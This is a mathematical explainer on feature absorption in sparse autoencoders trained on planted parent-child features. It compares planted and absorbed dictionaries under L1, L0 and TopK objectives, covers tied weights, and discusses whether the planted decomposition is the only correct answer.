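# Feature absorption in planted hierarchies: how recovery metrics score a sparser but unfaithful decomposition

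## Sparse autoencoders, planted features and the parent that goes silent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts a person can interpret. At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the activation vector, for each token (a word or a piece of one). The individual numbers rarely have a readable meaning. A common explanation is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations (the linear representation hypothesis), and that a model can fit in far more of these directions than the space has dimensions if they overlap a little (superposition). If both are right, and only a few concepts are present at a time, an SAE should be able to recover the directions from a large sample of activation vectors.

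Feature absorption can make this go wrong even when both assumptions hold. It arises when one concept implies another. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. An SAE trained on such data tends to learn a "starts with S" unit that stays at zero on "short", and a "short" unit that also adds the "starts with S" feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

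### What the network computes

The encoder of an SAE maps an activation vector x to a vector of hidden units, called latents, z = σ(Ex + e). The matrix E has one row per latent, e is a vector of offsets, and σ sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) or applies a stricter cut-off. A latent is active, or fires, when its value is above zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ = Dz + d, where d is another vector of offsets. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. The architecture doesn't require a latent's encoder row, which determines when it fires, to match its decoder column, which determines what it contributes.

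Training adjusts these matrices and offsets to minimise a loss. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) writes this loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z), plus an auxiliary term that some designs use to keep every latent in use. The first term is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction, and the second penalises latent activity, weighted by λ. In the standard design, S is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the activations. TopK SAEs omit this penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input, which directly caps the number of active latents (L0). Neither the reconstruction term nor the penalty depends on which concepts the latents represent, so the loss is low whenever a few latents are enough to reconstruct x.

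Older papers often use "feature" both for a concept in the model and for a hidden unit of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues use "feature" only for a true underlying variable of the data and call a hidden unit learned by the SAE a "latent", which may or may not correspond to a feature.

### Why researchers plant features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test SAEs indirectly. Most of these tests are collected in a suite called SAEBench. One measures how well a simple classifier can identify, say, a person's profession from a handful of latents. David Chanin, first author on the 2024 absorption paper, later audited the suite. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that two of the suite's metrics fell during training at some settings, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

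Reconstruction error is easy to measure on any model, but it is a poor substitute for measuring whether an SAE recovered the planted features. One experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on data built from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. Three designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the settings. Someone who saw only the reconstructions could not have known that the first three had failed to recover the directions.

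The experimenters could detect the failure because they had planted the features, meaning they had chosen the feature directions themselves. To plant features, an experimenter fixes a set of directions, decides how often and how strongly each feature fires, draws a random firing pattern, and adds up the directions of the features that fire. The SAE trains on these sums without being given the directions. The experimenter can then compare each latent's direction, and when it fires, with the features that generated the data.

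Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe such data as a lower-bound test, because an SAE design that fails where features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. They acknowledge that some concepts in real models may not be single directions, that nobody knows how many features or how much hierarchy to plant, and that real networks may contain phenomena no one has thought to include. The test also depends on the assumption that the planted list is the right answer and any departure from it is a mistake. That assumption is fairly safe for independent features, but it needs an argument when features depend on each other.

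### Hierarchy as implication

The dependence here is implication. Chanin and colleagues define one feature as the parent of another, its child, if the parent fires whenever the child does. The parent can also fire without the child. For example, a "starts with S" feature fires on "short", but also on many other words. The definition doesn't restrict the features' directions, so parent and child can be orthogonal.

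After drawing the firing pattern, the generator plants a hierarchy by setting each child to zero wherever its parent is silent. This lowers the child's firing rate. A child drawn on 5% of inputs, with a parent drawn independently on 25%, would fire on only 1.25%. To keep the child at 5%, the generator must draw it at 20%, the target rate divided by the parent's rate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build in a correction of this kind. Without it, an experiment that compares independent with hierarchical features would change the children's firing rates as well as the hierarchy.

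### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues illustrate absorption by comparing two solutions. In the one a human reader would hope for, each latent fires on one feature and adds that feature's direction.

| Hoped-for solution | Encoder: fires on | Decoder: adds |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Latent 2 | "short" | "short" |

The absorbed solution changes one cell in each row.

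| Absorbed solution | Encoder: fires on | Decoder: adds |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | "starts with S" and not "short" | "starts with S" |
| Latent 2 | "short" | "short" + "starts with S" |

On the word "short", the hoped-for solution uses both latents, while the absorbed one uses only the second. The same paper proves that this reduction in active latents lowers the training loss. Latent 1 still has the decoder direction of "starts with S" and still fires on "sun", "sister" and "seven", so anyone who inspected its direction or read its strongest examples would give it that label and have no reason to suspect that it fails to fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues traced a case of this kind, with a latent for "short", in Google's Gemma 2 model.

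*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines absorption more abstractly. It treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In a hierarchy, the child's set lies inside the parent's. Absorption occurs when the parent's latent does not fire on some part of the child's set that has nonzero probability.

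The set version is easy to apply, but it includes some cases that the tables exclude and misses others that they include. It doesn't depend on decoders, so a parent latent whose threshold is too high would qualify even if no other latent had taken over the missing direction. It also counts a latent as firing however weak the activation, so it misses a milder form that Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. They produced this form by letting the parent's strength vary from input to input. With the parent alone at full strength, the parent's latent had an activation of 1.00. With the child also present, the activation dropped to 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75 with the child present, the activation was zero, and only this case counts as absorption under the set version.

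*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense, for a dictionary in which the children merge into the parent, so that apple, banana and pear share one direction for fruit. The SAE then uses fewer latents but loses detail, and the reconstruction gets worse. In the sense of Chanin and colleagues, the parent goes missing on some inputs, and the reconstruction can remain perfect, which makes the loss much harder to notice. Absorption below always has this second meaning.

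### Splitting is different, though not in its sets

Absorption is easily confused with feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in an SAE trained on the first layer of Gemma 2. It had two latents for "starts with L", one for tokens with a lowercase l and one for tokens with a capital L. This split does little harm, because each latent has an obvious description, the two together cover the concept, and the finer division is more useful for some purposes.

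To detect splits, they trained a classifier for the letter on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an additional latent raised the classifier's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. They then looked for absorption only among the tokens that all of these latents missed. Had they not identified splits first, the lowercase latent's failure to fire on capital L would have looked like absorption.

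Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe splitting as a broad latent whose set is roughly the union of several narrower ones with hardly any overlap. The absorbed solution for "short" also fits that description, because its two latents fire on "S-words other than short" and on "short", which do not overlap and together make up all the S-words. The firing sets alone therefore cannot distinguish this absorption from a split. The difference is that people have a use for the category "lowercase l" but not for "S-words other than short". Chanin and colleagues more or less concede this when they define absorption as a problematic form of splitting with seemingly arbitrary exceptions. Whether absorption is an error depends partly on who finds those exceptions arbitrary.

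Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined the first-letter task in a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 with about four thousand latents. They found that 99.99% of the absorbing latents had firing sets that neither contained the parent latent's set nor lay inside it, and half of the tokens these latents fired on did not begin with the letter. This suggests that absorption in a real model can be an overlap between the model's own concepts, even where the human labels nest perfectly. Planted data removes this complication by making the nesting exact.

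### Two dictionaries for the same data

In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues planted four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space, all with magnitude 1. One fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features fire only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The SAE learned the absorbed pattern for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

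This example has only two features, a parent and a child. Their directions, p and c, are orthogonal unit vectors, so p·p = c·c = 1 and p·c = 0. The parent fires on 25% of inputs, and the child fires on 5%, always with the parent. The input is therefore 0 on 75% of draws, p on 20%, and p + c on 5%. With ReLU latents and no offsets, the planted dictionary (one latent per planted feature) and the absorbed dictionary are as follows.

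| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, latent 1 | p | p |
| Planted, latent 2 | c | c |
| Absorbed, latent 1 | p − c | p |
| Absorbed, latent 2 | c | p + c |

A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder row with the input, or zero if that product is negative. For the input p, latent 1 of the absorbed dictionary has activation (p − c)·p = 1 and latent 2 has c·p = 0, so the decoder returns p. For p + c, latent 1 has activation (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0 and latent 2 has c·(p + c) = 1, so the decoder returns p + c from latent 2 alone. The planted dictionary also returns p for the first input and p + c for the second, but it produces p + c by adding the separate directions p and c.

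| Input | Share of inputs | Planted activations (z₁, z₂) | Absorbed activations (z₁, z₂) | Reconstruction by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| p | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | p |
| p + c | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | p + c |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. If decoder columns are held to length 1, as in many implementations, the absorbed column becomes (p + c)/√2 and its latent fires at √2, so their product is still p + c. The two dictionaries differ in a single activation on 5% of inputs, but those make up 20% of the inputs where the parent is present.

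Given the input c, the planted dictionary would return c, but the absorbed one would return p + c, adding a parent that was not there. The hierarchy guarantees that this input never occurs, so reconstruction error cannot reveal the difference, however much data is drawn from the same source.

The absorbed dictionary also hides the relation between the two features. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) note in *Tree SAE* that existing methods look for hierarchies among latents by activation coverage, the assumption that a child is active only when its parent is. They add a condition on reconstruction to get a deeper link between levels. Here latent 2 is active only where latent 1 is inactive, so a search for coverage between them would find no hierarchy, even though hierarchy is the only structure in the data.

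Both the planted dictionary and the absorbed one can be built by hand, without training. Chanin's audit included an SAE built this way from the true features, which scored perfectly against the planted truth by construction. Because neither dictionary is trained, bad optimisation can't explain a gap between their scores. Any gap must come from the metric and the difference in the table.

Researchers have not settled how to interpret such a gap. Chanin and colleagues regard absorption as a failure because a latent with hidden exceptions is an unreliable detector, which is a serious problem if it is meant to detect bias or deception. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues consider it an open question whether a uniquely correct SAE dictionary exists. If none does, a score based on distance from the planted list may penalise a legitimate alternative. A metric based only on reconstruction will give the planted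 and absorbed dictionaries the same score. The absorbed dictionary could therefore be wrong, equally good, or different in a way the chosen metric does not measure, and the table of inputs and outputs is not enough to decide which.

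## Find out which decomposition the training objective prefers

The planted and absorbed dictionaries both reconstruct the parent-and-child data exactly, so their losses can differ only in the sparsity term. A tester can calculate that term by hand before training and use the result to interpret a poor recovery score. More data or a better optimiser may improve the score if the SAE failed to find the planted features, but not if it found a dictionary with a lower loss than the planted one.

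### From no absorption to full absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in the same setting as the running example of one parent and one child, with an L1 penalty. They assume that other latents handle every other feature perfectly, so they can leave the rest of the data out of the calculation.

They connect the two dictionaries by a family of intermediate ones, with a parameter δ that runs from 0 to 1.

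| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | p − δc | p |
| Latent 2 | c | c + δp |

This is the planted dictionary at δ = 0 and the absorbed one at δ = 1. The first step of the proof shows that every dictionary in between also reconstructs the data exactly. For every δ, the input p activates only latent 1, and the decoder returns p. For the input p + c, latent 1 has activation 1 − δ and latent 2 has activation 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c, because latent 2 adds the δp that latent 1 leaves out.

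The second step is to add up the activations. They sum to 1 on input p at every δ, and to 2 − δ on p + c. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features fire and p₁₀ the probability that the parent fires alone, the expected L1 norm is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, which falls by p₁₁ per unit increase in δ. In the running example, p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, so the expected L1 norm falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1.

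Reconstruction error is zero throughout, so there is nothing for the penalty to trade against, and any penalty weight λ above zero gives the absorbed dictionary the lower loss. (The merging of children into a parent that Zhang and colleagues call absorption in *HiPACE* is different in this respect, since it lowers the loss only above a threshold value of λ.)

L0, the number of active latents, is 0.30 for every δ below 1 and drops to 0.25 only at full absorption (δ = 1), because until then latent 1 stays active on p + c, however weakly. A pure L0 penalty is therefore also lower for the absorbed dictionary than for the planted one, but partial absorption doesn't reduce it.

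### Correcting for the length of the decoder column

The proof doesn't fix the lengths of the decoder columns, but L1 penalties are comparable only when all the columns have the same length. The child's decoder column, c + δp, has length √(1 + δ²), which grows from 1 to 1.414 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The L1 penalty depends only on the activations, so part of its apparent reduction comes from the longer column and not from absorption. Multiplying every decoder column by ten and dividing every encoder row by ten would cut the L1 penalty of any dictionary to a tenth without changing any reconstruction.

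Dividing the child's column by √(1 + δ²) brings it back to length 1, and multiplying its latent's activation by the same factor keeps the reconstruction unchanged. The penalty on p + c then becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

| δ | Latent 1 on p + c | Latent 2 on p + c | L1 on p + c | Expected L1 | Expected L1 in the original proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.618 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
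| 1 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The slope of the corrected cost is −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), which is negative for every δ, so Chanin and colleagues' conclusion still holds. The saving is about 10% of the total L1 cost, instead of the 17% their formula implies. Each further increase in δ also saves less, as the slope goes from −1 at δ = 0 to −0.29 at δ = 1.

The choice of the L1 norm matters as well. If the objective penalized squared activations instead, the corrected penalty on p + c would be (1 − δ)² + 1 + δ², which equals 2 at δ = 0 and δ = 1 and falls to 1.5 at δ = 0.5. The planted and absorbed dictionaries would then have equal penalties, and a half-absorbed one would have a lower penalty than either. A tester who uses an unusual penalty has to redo this calculation.

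### No dictionary does better

The proof compares dictionaries within one family, and Chanin and colleagues' conclusion assumes that the SAE learns weights of that form. A dictionary outside the family might have an even lower training loss. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, also covers those dictionaries for the running example.

Suppose a dictionary has decoder columns d₁, d₂, … of length 1 and no decoder offset, and reconstructs an input exactly, so that x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … with no negative activations. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

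‖x‖ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + …

The right-hand side is the L1 penalty, so the L1 penalty of an input is at least the input's length, for any dictionary with any number of latents. The two sides are equal only if every active latent's column points in the same direction as x.

In the running example, the inputs 0, p and p + c have lengths 0, 1 and 1.414. Their average length, weighted by frequency, is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.414 = 0.271, which equals the absorbed dictionary's average L1. Average L0 also has a lower bound, 0.25, because every nonzero input needs at least one active latent and 25% of inputs are nonzero.

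| | Planted | Absorbed | Lowest possible with exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L1, columns of length 1 | 0.30 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The absorbed dictionary still has the lower loss when the SAE is free to reconstruct its input inexactly, and an L1 penalty does favor undershooting a little. The penalty is at least λ times the length of the output, so the lowest possible loss on each input x comes from an output that points in the direction of x and is shorter than x by λ/2. The absorbed dictionary can reach this minimum for both p and p + c, with an encoder offset of −λ/2 on each latent. The planted dictionary can't reach it for p + c, because neither of its columns points in that direction.

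The loss falls from the first small step in δ, so the planted dictionary is not even a local optimum of this objective. Better optimisation will move an SAE away from the planted features.

When a parent has several children, all of them can absorb it completely without causing reconstruction error only if no two fire on the same input. If two do, the decoder adds the parent twice, and no latent can subtract the excess because activations are never negative. The first-letter task meets this condition, since a token can't be both "short" and "sister".

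### What trained SAEs learned

In Chanin and colleagues' four-feature toy experiment, absorption appeared with the hierarchy, as the calculation predicts, but not when the features fired independently. They trained on 100 million activations with a penalty weight of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so even a very weak penalty was enough to produce absorption.

In the independent run, the two features also fire together sometimes, and a latent for p + c would lower the L1 cost on those inputs, but the SAE had no latent to spare for it. Latents can add their columns but not subtract them, so two latents can reconstruct only the inputs that lie in the angle between their columns. Independent features produce p alone, c alone and p + c, and the only two columns with all three inputs between them are p and c themselves. In a hierarchy, c never occurs alone. The remaining inputs, p and p + c, span only half of the angle,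 so the second column can rotate from c towards p + c. This rotation steadily lowers the L1 cost because it brings the columns closer to the inputs.

If this is right, an SAE with spare latents should combine even independent features. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post from the group behind the original absorption paper, describes this happening in an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent features, each firing on 20% of inputs. The SAE learned a latent for two of the features together, in addition to latents for each of them separately. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, had already discussed the argument that one latent for two features that fire together incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two separate ones. The training objective can therefore favour combined latents without any hierarchy. The hierarchy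 removes the inputs that would otherwise keep the columns from changing.

#### When the parent's strength varies

Chanin and colleagues produced partial absorption by adding variation (0.1) to the parent's strength. The activations of both latents show how much of the parent each one represents.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
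| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit the corrected version of the δ family closely. If the child's latent fires at √(1 + δ²) = 1.27, then δ is 0.78, so this latent adds 0.78 of the parent whenever it fires. The parent's latent supplies the rest, 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 in the second row and 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 in the third. In the last row, the child's latent adds slightly more of the parent than the input contains, so the parent's latent goes to zero and a small error remains. With the unscaled columns of the published proof, the child's latent would have fired at 1 instead of 1.27.

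The same row shows why absorption stops short of δ = 1. When the parent is weak, the input lies closer to c than p + c does, so a column that leans further towards p overshoots more of these inputs. If the 0.1 is a standard deviation, 0.78 is about two standard deviations below the average strength. The child's latent would then represent roughly the amount of parent that is nearly always present, and the parent's latent would supply the rest.

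At full strength this solution has an L1 penalty of 1.49 on an input with both features, compared with 2 for the planted dictionary and 1.41 for full absorption. But both latents are still active, so L0 on that input is the same as for the planted dictionary and doesn't reveal the partial absorption.

#### When the child sometimes fires alone

In another variant, the child fired with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The data then contain c on its own, so absorption causes some reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues still found a weak form of absorption. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. The child's latent fired at 1.05 with the parent and 0.95 without it.

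These activations correspond to a δ of about 0.33. When the child fires alone, the decoder would return roughly 0.90 of the child plus 0.30 of the absent parent. A little absorption still lowers the loss, because for small δ the L1 saving grows in proportion to δ, while the squared error grows only as δ². The loss is lowest at about δ = λp₁₁/(2q), where q is the probability that the child fires alone. Absorption therefore doesn't require the child to always imply the parent. The optimal amount now depends on λ, which made no difference to the preferred dictionary under a strict hierarchy.

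The size of the effect is harder to explain. With 19 joint firings for every solitary one and λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵, the formula gives a δ of about 0.0003, a thousand times smaller than the measured value. Chanin and colleagues describe the settings as those of the main experiment, but either this run used a much stronger penalty or training ended some distance from the minimum. I would not use this run to estimate how much absorption an imperfect hierarchy produces.

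### Fixed budgets of active latents

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so the argument above doesn't apply to them directly. Chanin and colleagues tested a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the k × B largest activations in a batch of B inputs, so that k is an average and some inputs can use more latents than others. They planted 12 orthogonal features. Ten fired independently on 15% of inputs, the parent fired on 40%, and the child fired on 60% of the inputs where the parent did. With k = 2, the SAE learned a clear absorption pattern. (A figure caption gives k = 12, but that would let every planted feature have an active latent on every input, so 2 is almost certainly the correct value.)

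The outcome of this experiment depends on k. The planted dictionary needs an average of 10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 active latents to reconstruct everything. The absorbed dictionary needs an average of 1.90, because its parent latent fires on only 16% of inputs. With a budget of k = 2, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly, while the planted one has to leave out activations it needs. If k were 2.14 or more, both would have zero error, and the objective would not favor either. The starting weights and the course of training would then determine which one appeared.

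Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied the effect of too small a budget more generally. They planted 50 correlated features, of which 11 fired on an average input, and trained a BatchTopK SAE with a budget of 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the true features with the same budget. They proved that when the budget is below the true average, the planted dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

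A smaller experiment in the same paper shows directly that training can move an SAE away from the true features. Five features each fired on 40% of inputs, so two fired at a time on average. One of them, the shared feature, was positively correlated with the other four. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the true features with a budget of 1.8, the SAE moved away from them and mixed the shared feature into the other four latents. With a budget of 2, the SAE learned the true features.

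That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over to a strict hierarchy. In correlated data, any feature can still fire without any particular other one, and such inputs limit how far the dictionary's columns can shift toward other features' directions. A planted hierarchy has no inputs where the child fires without its parent. Setting k to the planted average removes the absorbed dictionary's advantage but doesn't give the planted one an advantage.

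### Stuck, or already at the minimum?

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a different account of absorption in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that hierarchies give rise to absorption as a partial minimum, a point where changing the encoder or the decoder alone can't reduce the loss. Such a point can be far from the best solution. In their small example of a partial minimum, one latent fires for two unrelated features, the other never fires, and the loss is 1 although zero is possible.

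This would be better news for testers, because a new starting point or a better optimiser can get an SAE out of a bad partial minimum. But it can't be the explanation in the running example, where the absorbed dictionary has no reconstruction error and the lowest possible L1. Tang and colleagues analyse a loss made up only of reconstruction error, on which the planted and absorbed dictionaries score equally. They also approximate this loss by treating features one at a time, which is accurate when features seldom fire together, but a child in a planted hierarchy always fires with its parent. Their theory may still describe some of the absorption in trained SAEs, particularly where the hierarchy is loose.

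Planted data makes the two explanations easy to tell apart. The tester builds the planted dictionary by hand, computes its full loss with the λ or k used in the actual run, and compares that with the trained SAE's loss. If the planted dictionary has the lower loss, training got stuck. If the trained SAE has the lower loss, the objective is responsible, and a second run started from the planted weights should drift away from them, as it did in *Sparse but Wrong*.

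### Tying the encoder to the decoder

If the training objective causes absorption, the remedy has to change the objective or restrict the weights. Absorption depends on latent 1 having different decoder and encoder vectors, p and p − c. A tied SAE rules this out because it uses the same vector for both. If the absorbed decoder columns p and (p + c)/√2 were also the encoder rows, the input p would activate both latents, and the decoder would return 1.5p + 0.5c instead of p.

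*Broken Latents* reports that tying the weights removes absorption in the four-feature toy model. Tying also worked when the SAE had more latents than features; the SAE learned one latent per feature and left the others unused. The post's explanation is that a tied SAE is biased towards orthogonal latents because it has no other way to keep them from interfering.

However, orthogonality alone doesn't single out the planted features. The columns (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2 are also orthogonal, and a tied SAE with these columns also reconstructs every input in the running example. Only the second latent fires on p + c, while both fire on p, so the expected L1 penalty is 1.414 × (p₁₀ + p₁₁), compared with p₁₀ + 2p₁₁ for the planted pair. With a rare child, the planted pair has the lower penalty, at 0.30 against 0.354. The alternative pair has the lower penalty once the child fires on more than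 about 41% of the parent's inputs. In the four-feature toy model, the child fired on 20% of them, so this calculation predicts the model's success with tied weights. The 12-feature data, with a child on 60% of the parent's inputs, would be a harder test under an L1 penalty.

Even where tying the encoder and decoder weights prevents absorption, the SAE loses the extra sparsity that absorption provided. Tying also rules out the legitimate use of separate encoder weights to reduce interference. When feature directions overlap, as they must in superposition, an untied encoder row can tilt away from neighbouring features to avoid picking them up. A tied row can't tilt without changing what the latent adds to the reconstruction, so some interference gets through.

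A more serious limit appears when there are fewer latents than features. *Broken Latents* describes a tied SAE with five latents trained on 20 orthogonal features of different strengths and frequencies. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered the five that contributed most to the error. When two of those five were then made children of a weaker feature that had no latent, both children's latents took on part of the parent, and each acquired a negative component of the other child. This is closer to feature hedging than to absorption, and it can occur with a single latent. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that one tied latent trained on a parent and child has its lowest loss at a direction between p and p + c.

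The same group trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still found problems that looked like absorption. In their toy data, tying failed when the SAE had fewer latents than there were features, and they think this is almost certainly the case for SAEs on language models.

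## Decide whether the planted answer is the only correct one

The training loss explains why an SAE moves away from the planted features, but it doesn't show whether those features were the right answer. Testers usually assume they were, because the generator's code has one variable for the parent and one for the child. In the running example, a second generator with neither variable produces exactly the same activations.

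### Two generators, one set of activations

The original generator fires the parent p on 25% of inputs and adds the child c on a fifth of those. The alternative generator has two features that never fire together. One has direction p and strength 1, and fires on 20% of inputs. The other has direction (p + c)/√2 and strength √2, and fires on 5%.

| Output | Share of inputs | Original generator | Alternative generator |
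|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | nothing fires | nothing fires |
| p | 20% | parent | feature with direction p |
| p + c | 5% | parent and child | feature with direction (p + c)/√2 |

Both generators produce each output with the same probability, so an SAE, a clustering algorithm or a statistical test that receives only activations can't be used to determine which generator the experimenter ran, however large the sample. The absorbed dictionary matches the alternative generator's features one to one. If the experimenter had written that generator, the absorbed dictionary would count as perfect recovery, and the planted dictionary would be scored as wrong.

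This equivalence and the cases that follow are derivations from the definitions, not published results.

The alternative features look less natural than p and c because they overlap (their cosine similarity is 0.71), whereas p and c are orthogonal. But requiring orthogonality alone doesn't make the planted answer unique, because the columns (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2 from the discussion of tied SAEs are orthogonal too. Requiring each feature to fire at one constant strength leaves three pairs: p with c, p with p + c, and p + c with −c. (The last pair describes every S-word as "short" and then subtracts "short" from the others.) Of these, only p with c is orthogonal, so the two requirements together make the planted answer unique. A tester can announce both in advance, but they are still assumptions about features that the tester can't confirm from the activations.

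### How much of the parent a child can take over

Let a be the parent's strength on an input and b the child's. For any number δ,

a·p + b·c = (a − δb)·p + b·(c + δp).

On the right-hand side, the child's column contains δ of the parent, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. Activations can't be negative, so this is valid only if δb ≤ a on every input. The largest possible δ is therefore the lowest ratio of parent strength to child strength, a/b, in the data.

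If the ratio is the same on every input with the child, δ can equal it, and the parent's latent is not needed on those inputs. Absorption is then complete and without any error, as in the running example, where the ratio is 1. Scaling the whole input doesn't change this, because 0.5p + 0.5c lies on the same ray as p + c.

If the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's varies, partial absorption is exact up to the lowest ratio. For example, if the parent's strength ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the child's is always 1, the child's column can absorb up to half of the parent. A small random variation, like the 0.1 in the partial-absorption experiment of Chanin and colleagues, leaves most of the ambiguity.

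Planting siblings that sometimes fire together limits absorption but doesn't make the planted answer unique. When several children fire together, their shares of the parent add up, and the total must not exceed a. For example, if two children of strength 1 sometimes fire together under a parent of strength 1, each can absorb half of the parent, or one can absorb all of it and the other none.

### When the parent never fires alone

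Suppose exactly one child fires whenever the parent does, and every strength is 1. The inputs are then p + c₁, p + c₂ and so on. Adding any vector v to the parent and subtracting it from every child leaves the inputs unchanged, because (p + v) + (c₁ − v) = p + c₁. The parent's direction can therefore be anything. Choosing v = −p removes the parent and leaves one latent per child.

Requiring orthogonal directions and constant strengths doesn't help here. Take p = (1, 0, 0), c₁ = (0, 1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 0, 1), so that the inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Another set of orthogonal unit vectors gives the same inputs:

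| | Planted | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | (1, 0, 0) | (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
| Child 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (2/3, 1/3, −2/3) |
| Child 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (2/3, −2/3, 1/3) |
| Parent + child 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Parent + child 2 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

The cosine similarity between the two parents is only 1/3. The ambiguity arises because the generator planted three directions but the inputs span only a plane. Reflecting the planted directions across that plane gives the alternative directions and leaves the inputs unchanged.

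When strengths vary, the shift by v stays exact only if the parent's strength equals the total strength of the active children, or a fixed multiple of it. The generator in *HiPACE* meets this condition. Each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus its own residual, so the parent's strength is always the number of active children. Zhang and colleagues use this generator to compare the costs of different dictionaries. That comparison doesn't require a unique parent, but a recovery score against their parent direction would be arbitrary. First letters in a language model may be close to this case, since every token that starts with S is also some particular token.

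This ambiguity disappears when the parent's and child's strengths vary independently. Inputs with child 1 then spread over the plane through p and c₁, and inputs with child 2 spread over the plane through p and c₂. The two planes intersect only along the line through p, so the data determine the parent's direction even though the parent never occurs alone.

### When the strengths vary independently

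Now let a and b be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the parent sometimes fire alone. Inputs with both features fill the cone between p and c, but a single latent covers only one ray. Because a can be arbitrarily small relative to b, no positive δ satisfies δb ≤ a on every input.

The absorbed dictionary is therefore no longer equivalent to the planted one. With the encoder from the running example, it still reconstructs an input without error when the parent's strength a is at least the child's strength b, because the parent's latent adds the missing a − b of the parent's direction. When the parent is weaker, the reconstruction contains b − a too much of that direction. The squared error on the child's inputs averages 1/12, or 12.5% of their average squared length.

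An L1 penalty still favours a little absorption. For small δ, the penalised sum of activations falls by about δ/2 per input with the child, while the squared error rises by only δ³/12, because few inputs have a parent weak enough to cause an error. The loss is lowest near δ = √(2λ), which is 0.008 when the penalty weight λ is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.14 when it is 0.01. If the strength ratio is fixed, any positive λ favours complete absorption.

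δ can also be negative, which creates another ambiguity. The child's column then leans away from the parent, and the parent's latent fires more strongly to compensate. With δ = −1, the column is c − p and the parent's activation is a + b. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that this rewriting keeps every activation non-negative and each latent firing on the same inputs. Reconstruction error and L0 therefore can't rule it out. An L1 penalty can rule it out because the activations grow, and so can requiring the directions to be orthogonal.

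All of this assumes that the SAE has no spare latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, under an L1 penalty, a wide enough dictionary ends up with a separate latent for every ray of data, because one combined latent incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. A filled cone contains infinitely many rays, so a wider SAE will keep adding directions between p and c that match neither dictionary.

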